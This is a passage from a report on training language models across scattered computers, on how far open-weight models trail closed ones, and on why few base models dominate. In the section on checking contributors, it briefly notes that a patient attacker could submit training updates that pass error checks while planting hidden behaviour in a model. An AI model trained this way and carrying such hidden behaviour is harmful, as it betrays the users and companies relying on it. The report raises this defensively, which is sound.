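The sites can also send less data each time. Nous Research, an American company, developed a family of methods called DisTrO to do this. With its optimiser DeMo, the machines still exchange data after every step, but each one sends mainly the largest changes and adds up the small ones until they are large enough to send. Nous used DeMo to train a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, on its Psyche network.

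Covenant AI combined both approaches in 2026 to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain that each site trained for 30 steps and then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers. It sent only the 64 largest in each block, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The size of an update was therefore

72 billion × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

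At the usual 32 bits per number, the update would have been 288 gigabytes, about 146 times as large. The site added whatever it left out to its next update, so that information was not lost.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the sites spent 94.5% of their time computing. They say this assumes a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but each site had to download up to 20 updates of 2 gigabytes each, which would take more than ten minutes at that speed. So either the limit applied to each of a site's eight GPUs or the sites had faster connections. In both cases, an ordinary home connection would have been too slow.

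### What the runs produced

Prime Intellect, the American company that now hosts other developers' models, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 at up to 14 sites, each with eight H100s. It used DiLoCo, and the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps at 8 bits per number. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time training.

The table compares the main runs with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The operations for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Llama 2 are calculated as 6 per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues ran all the MMLU tests in the same way.

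| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites at a time, open to anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
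| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus the organiser's | No comparable score |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | One company | 65.6% |

Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a small Qwen model that Alibaba trained around the same time with a similar amount of compute, so its low score doesn't show that distributed training failed. Consilience's results are harder to defend, since it scored no better than guessing on MMLU and worse than a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. But the comparison can't separate the effect of DeMo from that of the data, and Nous was still developing the model.

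Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the approach works. It matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, but did slightly worse on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, almost three years earlier, so Covenant should have benefited from better data and methods. Covenant's chat model scored 63.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, while K2-Chat, an older model of similar size trained on a single cluster, scored 79.0%.

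Covenant-72B was also the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues published their results in March 2026. Macrocosmos later announced distributed pretraining at the scale of 100 billion parameters in *Orion-100B*. But a model's parameter count doesn't show how much training it has had. Training a dense model of that size on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²² operations, an eighth of what Covenant-72B took.

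### Fitting the model on a home computer

In DiLoCo and Covenant's version of it, every site needs a full copy of the model. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs more than a terabyte. Covenant therefore required each site to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Macrocosmos says cost about $50 an hour. Anyone with this hardware could join without permission, but few people have it.

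One solution is to give each site only part of the model. *FoMoE* (2026) does this with mixture-of-experts models by placing only some of the experts at each site. The paper tests the method on smaller models but only projects the savings for models with around 100 billion parameters.

Pluralis Research, a company that builds systems for shared training, split the 32 layers of its 8.6-billion-parameter model among outside machines, with four layers on each. Text entered at the first four layers, and each machine passed its results to a machine with the next four. The intermediate results for one passage of 4,096 tokens totaled 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis cut their size a hundredfold by restricting them to a smaller set of numbers, which reduced the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

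The run took 40 days in May and June 2026, and 330 outside machines took part at some point. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of chip capacity as a standard system would on a cluster of H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, the training error rose briefly and recovered without anyone stepping in.

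The error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. Both runs used the same hundredfold compression, so the comparison tests the effect of unreliable machines but not how much the compression itself reduced quality. The comparison run was also less than half as long.

Most of the participants used machines more powerful than a typical home computer, and many were probably using professional workstations or rented servers. Pluralis required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, plus 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory. By the end, the most common graphics card was the L40S, which is made for data centres.

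Pluralis also supplied a large part of the hardware. Only its machines ran the first and last groups of layers, which accounted for 30% of the pooled computing power, and it kept four machines in every other group. Avraham and colleagues describe a system in which no single party ever holds all the weights. That could make a shared model a club good, because outsiders couldn't copy it and contributors could charge for its use. In this run, however, Pluralis had machines in every group of layers and saved regular copies of the model, so it could have assembled all the weights.

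### Reinforcement learning needs less contact

Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do independently. They download the current model, write their attempts and send back the text. A 10,000-token attempt is only tens of kilobytes. The download is much larger. A 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight is 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to download at 1 gigabit a second. But in asynchronous reinforcement learning the machines don't need every new version, and can keep working with a model that is often two to five updates old.

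Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems for a smaller group of training machines, which updated a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training machines discarded problems on which all the attempts earned the same reward. This shifted more of the work to the generating machines, which used four times as much compute as the training machines. The finished model was only slightly better than the one Prime Intellect started from, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

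Generating attempts also takes less memory than training, and the results are fairly easy to check. The trainer checks them by running the program that sets the reward, and it can process an attempt much faster than another machine can generate one.

### Checking strangers' work

A training run that anyone can join is exposed to contributors whose machines are faulty, who copy other people's work to collect a reward, or who want to damage the model. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience avoided most of these problems by accepting only approved participants.

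Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to check contributors' updates. In each round, a checking program samples the submitted updates and measures the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying each one. It also compares how much each update helps on text assigned to the contributor and on other text. An update that helps more on the other text probably didn't come from the assigned work, so its sender gets a negative score. The system scales down unusually large updates so that no single contributor can dominate the average.

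These checks used up some of the available compute. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates in each round, and the system used the updates from 16.9 of them. About 30% of the submitted work therefore never reached the model, a loss that the 94.5% figure does not include. The organisers wanted some spare sites to replace any that dropped out.

Pluralis mainly checked contributors before they joined. A central server confirmed that each machine was fast enough and ran an unaltered copy of the software, then gave it a temporary digital pass that other machines could verify. Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew the pass.

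Both systems should catch broken machines and lazy contributors. A patient attacker is more dangerous, because an update can reduce the error on test batches and still train hidden behaviour into the model. A company planning to use such a model in its product would have to test for hidden behaviour itself.

### Who pays the contributors

Volunteers may lend a machine for a few weeks out of curiosity, but a group that has to train a new model every year needs a steadier supply of computers. One unsolved problem listed in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) is how to reward people so that they keep contributing over long training runs.

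Contributors to Covenant-72B were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues its own token, TAO. On April 9, 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left the network and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised system. TAO fell 15% before partly recovering, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports. Covenant AI also said Steeves had suspended its token payments, but he replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). People who had rented expensive servers in return for tokens could lose money from either the dispute or a fall in the token's price. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much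 larger model on the same part of the network.

Pooling rented servers doesn't seem to save money. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, Covenant-72B needed about 80 days of uninterrupted training. At $50 an hour for each of 24.4 active sites, that would cost roughly $2.4 million. The main pretraining phase of Olmo 3 took more than twice as many operations and cost a little under $2 million at the Allen Institute's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. These prices are for different chips, but the comparison suggests that any saving has to come from otherwise idle machines, whose owners may accept little more than the cost of electricity.

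### How far these runs are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that compute for these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the internet runs would take about five and a half years to catch up.

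The 2026 runs don't fit that trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B is within this range and Pluralis-8B is below it, so growth slowed sharply unless Orion-100B or another run was far larger.

The gap may also matter less than it seems. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B took. Covenant AI would still need Anthropic's methods to get a similar model from that much compute.

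Epoch AI estimated a likely upper limit from other projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is less than frontier models use but six times what DeepSeek-V3 used, so it would be enough for most of the products in this report if the machines worked efficiently. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. However, the owners of Bitcoin equipment are paid in a valuable currency.

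### What Prime Intellect sells now

Prime Intellect became known for training models on scattered computers, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place. It now offers hosted training, inference and computing power on its website. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's coding agent rewrote its own software using more than 200 billion tokens from Prime Intellect's inference service. The agent has processed over 8 trillion tokens since August, so the company has a business outside volunteer training.

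People do seem willing to lend hardware. The Pluralis run received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted only 208, mostly because it was full. The weak point seems to be demand. A software company that wants a custom model cares about price, speed and reliability, and it may have customer data that it can't send to strangers' machines. It can already rent a few servers in one data centre and fine-tune an open model there for far less than a new pretraining run would cost.

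Volunteer hardware makes more sense for a group that can't get a large cluster at any price or doesn't want to depend on a company that owns one. Even then, the group might do better to download a strong open model and use its members' machines for reinforcement learning, which needs less memory and much less communication than pretraining.

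## How far open models trail the best closed ones

A group that downloads an open model instead of pretraining its own can only start from what other developers have published. Analysts usually express the gap between open models and the best closed ones as a lag, which is the time between an open model and the first closed model that reached the same score.

### How to measure a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. The index uses item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. It puts models from different years on one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did.

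Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scores 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open model in the 29 days since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out. The average over time is therefore longer than the lag on release day:

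average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

If each new open model started 64 days behind and a new one appeared every 90 days, the average would be 109 days.

The lag also depends on the date from which K3.1 Pro is counted as available. Moonshot began offering it through its own service on October 23, when it was 52 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days as the time Moonshot took to catch up, but that figure includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights.

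A lag also doesn't show how far ahead the closed leader is now. The leader on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Nobody knows how long open models will take to reach 368, because a lag can only be measured after they reach a given score.

### Estimates from other methods

Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that it averaged four months. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

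This rule favors open models. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so an open model can count as level with a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

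Mozilla used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and the closed models' limit doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla concludes that open and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because a model still fails half the time on tasks at its limit.

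By about mid-2026, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on eight with private questions. The lag is the time between when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40%, and when an open model does.

Two government bodies have also tested open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in cybersecurity partly because defenders can use that time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

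Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has open models trailing the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and by about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | What it compares | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model on the Progress Index | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Daily average on the Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
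| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall capability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | First model to pass each score | About mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | First model to pass each score | About mid-2026 | 8–10 months |

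### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates use different dates and rules, but even for a single model, the lag depends on the tests chosen. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*. It was four months behind on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks and CAISI's cybersecurity tests, six months behind on CAISI's overall measure, and almost seven months behind on AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks.

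One reason is that public tests can leak into training. Their questions and answers circulate online, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one, a comparison that makes some allowance for one test being easier.

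Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Some of the difference may arise because rewriting a whole program takes different skills from fixing a bug.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores that way.

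Indexes also weight skills differently. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites, in which developers vote without knowing which model they are judging. On professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 rating points, according to Mozilla. With that lead, Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. The lag would look short on an index made up mostly of coding tests and much longer on one made up of long-document tests.

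Easy tests are poor measures of the gap between models. On one of CAISI's sets of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

AISI's simulated attacks may reveal more about sustained work. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It considers these results weaker evidence than those from its 70 short tasks because it has only a few simulations.

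All these estimates also leave out models that closed developers have not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's open model Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, was 175 days behind Fable 5. Counting from the end of Mythos's training would make the gap 289 days. But open developers also need time to test and publish their models, so a fair comparison would count from the end of training on both sides.

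### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open developers take to catch up has halved with each new kind of model. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and an open model took 8.5 months to match it. When coding agents became reliable in late 2025, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The claim of halving rests on only three kinds of model, and 6 months is well over half of 8.5.

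The result also depends on the tests. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 was 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap with an update four months later.

AISI's figures also suggest a shorter lag than in 2025. Others point the other way. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four months in early 2026. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend either:

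- Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024): 71 days
- DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025): 130 days
- Kimi K3 (July 2026): 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026): 64 days

Open models have probably caught up in some skills, especially coding, without getting closer in general.

### The forecast for December 3, 2026

In June 2026, the founder of the hosting company Doubleword forecast in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) that open models' lag would disappear around December 3. Dborin plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extended a straight line through the points to zero.

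The gap did shrink on the same index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Dborin didn't take the forecast very seriously, and then repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other measures.

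On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was well behind both the closed leaders and K3.1 Pro. The forecast was about three months too low, and the flat average of nearly five months was about two months too high.

However, Raschka used the Progress Index, while Dborin had extrapolated the Intelligence Index. By December, the Intelligence Index had changed too much to check Dborin's extrapolation directly. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that none of the tests in the June version remained in its original form.

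The forecast had nearly come true on the older tests. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on October 23, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index.

| Model | Score on October 23 | Score in version 5, October 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 58 |
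| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights from November 4) | 55 | 46 |

The gap between the best closed and best open model grew from 3 points to 12 in four days when Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, although the models were the same. In the new version, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis also added new coding and science tests and removed several older ones. Scores on the two versions are not equivalent, but the order of the models also changed.

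The change fits the idea that open models do better on public tests, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on those tests. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon also lost points, and the new tests measure partly different skills.

The lag also may not fall to zero in a straight line. Distillation from closed models can shorten it, but an open developer that wants to reach the frontier first has to find its own improvements.

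### Chinese and American open models

Chinese developers make the best open models. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led with 337 points, and the best American open model, Ergo, had 323. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier. By that measure, the best Chinese and American open models were 84 days apart.

The United States leads China when closed models are included. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. China leads among open models largely because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their strongest models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed.

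The lag therefore depends on the plans of a few companies. EconoTimes reports that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, until 2027, and could lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. If the other companies also released nothing better, the lag would grow by a day each day.

### When a small organisation can afford to run one

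A small organisation may not be able to run a model as soon as it can download the weights. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s. A practical installation needs more hardware than it takes to hold the weights, such as the eight servers for K3, which cost about $140,000 a month.

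Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The model would just fit on one such server, at about $17,500 a month. It would leave little room for long conversations, and the compression might make it less accurate. A company could therefore cut its hardware bill to about an eighth by accepting a model three months further behind.

Open models that run on smaller machines trail by more. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. People may therefore wait several times as long for a model they can run at home as for the first open weights. The access effect shortens this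 wait, because better methods also fit a given capability into a smaller model.

Most small organisations can rent an open model from a host instead, but the newest ones are not always cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the average cost of a task on its index in July:

| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $0.94 |
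| GLM-5.2 (open) | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | $0.04 |

K3 cost almost as much as a closed model, while V4 Pro, released three months earlier, cost a small fraction of that. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, so V4 Pro's advantage is now smaller.

Moonshot launched its open-weight K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55. A company that only wanted to rent a capable model therefore had little reason to choose K3.1 Pro unless it did better on the company's own tasks or used fewer tokens. The open weights are worth more to a company that wants to adapt the model or run it itself.

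## Why many products rest on a few base models

Companies that adapt open models tend to choose the same ones. Cursor, Cognition and Harvey started from versions of Moonshot's Kimi, while Thomson Reuters and Intercom have used Alibaba's Qwen. Cheap training has produced a huge number of adapted models, but very few of their makers paid for pretraining.

### Which models the adaptations come from

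The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, where developers who upload an adapted model can name its base model in a tag. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used these tags to trace new adaptations of about 1,500 leading open language models. They excluded adaptations with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to run on a home computer.

In January 2024, European developers, mainly the French company Mistral, supplied the base models for 58% of new adaptations. By August 2024, Meta led with 44%. By February 2026, Meta's share had fallen to 11%, while the share of Alibaba's Qwen models had risen to 69% from 1% two years earlier. The release of Qwen3.5 that month may have raised Qwen's share, but it had been at least 40% since May 2025.

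Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

index = Σ (market share)²

When concentration is measured by summing the squares of developers' shares, a monopoly scores 1 and two equal competitors score 0.5. Qwen's and Meta's shares in February 2026 alone give 0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49, so the supply of base models was about as concentrated as if two equal developers had shared it. However, the lead changed hands twice in about two years, so although developers who build on these models gather around one family at a time, they have been willing to leave it.

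The tags don't cover models that companies keep private, which probably include most of those in commercial products. Counting tags also gives a student's experiment the same weight as a model with a million users.

Other counts vary with the definition. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. A looser definition may explain part of the difference. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives but more than 200,000 models with Qwen in their tags.

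By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). But software agents created about one in seven of the site's new repositories in September, so these totals are becoming a less reliable measure of how many people are building models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found less concentration. It analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of the base model. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 had more than half.

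Longpre and colleagues included image generators and models that sort or search text, while Lambert and Brand looked only at models that write text. The broader study also ended before Qwen's share of adaptations peaked, and Longpre and colleagues warned that Qwen and DeepSeek might bring a new period of concentration. Lambert and Brand's result is more relevant to a software company that wants a language model.

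Even developers of very large models often start from another developer's weights. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were derived from Chinese models. That count overstates American dependence because it includes compressed copies and versions that chip companies had only converted for their own hardware. Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI released original American models of that size.

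### Whose models people use

An adaptation may never reach a customer, so market shares need separate evidence. Menlo Ventures estimates that three companies hold 88% of the market, counting only production use by US enterprises that rent models through a programming interface. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites this estimate as a warning about concentration. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models, and Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so the figure suits both companies' interests.

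Open models do much better on services that let developers switch easily between suppliers. OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models through one interface. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten busiest models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. On a similar gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, open models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

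| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, US enterprises | Three closed providers have about 88% | Self-hosted models, other countries, changes since 2025 |
| OpenRouter, August 2026 | Eight of the top ten models are open | Customers who buy directly from a developer; all models below the top ten |
| Vercel, August 2026 | Open models have 56% of tokens | The same direct customers; how much people paid |
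| Hugging Face adaptations, February 2026 | Qwen is the base for 69% | Private models; how much anyone uses the adaptations |

These results can all be true at once. A bank with a contract for Claude does not appear in OpenRouter's figures, and a start-up that switches to the cheapest model every week barely affects Menlo's figures. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it over-represents models that are hard to get elsewhere. Cheap models also look more important when measured by tokens than by revenue. Still, the rise on Vercel is so fast that a share measured in 2025 may be well out of date.

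OpenRouter's data also show how quickly a leading open model can lose its users. In January 2025, Meta had 37.4% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only the ten most-used open models each month. A year later, no Meta model was in the top ten, and DeepSeek and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi together had 58% of the tokens.

A May 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData counted developers instead of tokens. Among developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including 50% who used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these figures gives about 40% of all the developers with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one, so closed models are slightly ahead in finished products even though more developers have tried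 open ones.

The gap between open and closed models in reaching production comes mostly from large companies. At small businesses, 53% of open-model users and 54% of closed-model users had reached production, compared with 57% and 73% at large enterprises. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, therefore blames poor tools rather than a shortage of money, which would have held back small firms more. Another likely reason is that closed providers sell their models with the security and privacy certificates that large companies require. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed too poorly.

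### What pushes users towards the same models

Base models have large fixed costs and almost no copying costs, which limits how many developers can make a living from them. If R is the total yearly income that base models can bring their developers, directly or through other sales, and F is what each developer must spend every year to stay competitive, then

number of developers ≤ R / F

Suppose R is $1 billion and F is $100 million, which leaves room for ten. If F grows 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, and R doubles each year, there is room for only five after three years. The access effect does not make room for more, because it lowers the cost of matching an old model, which users can already download for free.

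The developer of a slightly worse free model can't attract users by cutting its price, as sellers in most markets can. If one free model is worth $2 million a year to a company and another is worth $1.8 million, every well-informed user will pick the first unless the second is cheaper to run or better at some particular task. A 10% difference in value can therefore produce a much larger difference in use.

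In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) calls adoption "brutally concentrated", with only the most successful open models finding many users. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that adoption of newer developers such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai was quite limited in 2025. Lambert also observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. A newcomer then has to compete for new projects against more competitors every month.

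Popularity also makes a model more useful. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes a cycle in which more users create more adapted versions, which attract more users. A company that chooses Qwen can find tested training settings, compressed copies and engineers who have worked with it. Volunteers who repackage models strengthen the effect. Unsloth, a group that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's summer count.

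Alibaba gains from this because it releases models in many sizes. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI together. Automatic software tests download small models repeatedly, which inflates such totals. At the largest sizes, other developers do better, and DeepSeek's models get more use than Qwen's.

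### What keeps other models in use

Private data, unusual tasks and local languages give organisations reasons to build specialised models, such as the Māori speech models and the drug companies' version of OpenFold3. Models and datasets typically get the most use in the regions that produced them, according to Hugging Face's data. South Korea named five organisations in 2025 to build competitive national models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026.

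Governments also want control over where their data goes. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical workloads. But a ministry can satisfy such a rule by running Qwen on a server in its own country. Private data, distrust of American cloud companies and rules about data location all favour open weights, and for now most of the best open weights come from China. These factors lead to more adapted models, but not necessarily more base models.

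Distrust of Chinese models brings customers to American and European developers, even when their models are somewhat weaker. A company that worries about hidden behaviour or censorship in a Chinese model needs a base model from elsewhere, and the Republican chairs of two US House committees have called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk.

### Why companies give weights away

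A company that has already trained a model faces a fairly simple choice about releasing it. Release pays when

extra profit from other products > rental income lost to other hosts and to users who run the model themselves

The cost of training is already spent by then. It matters for whether the company can afford to train the next one.

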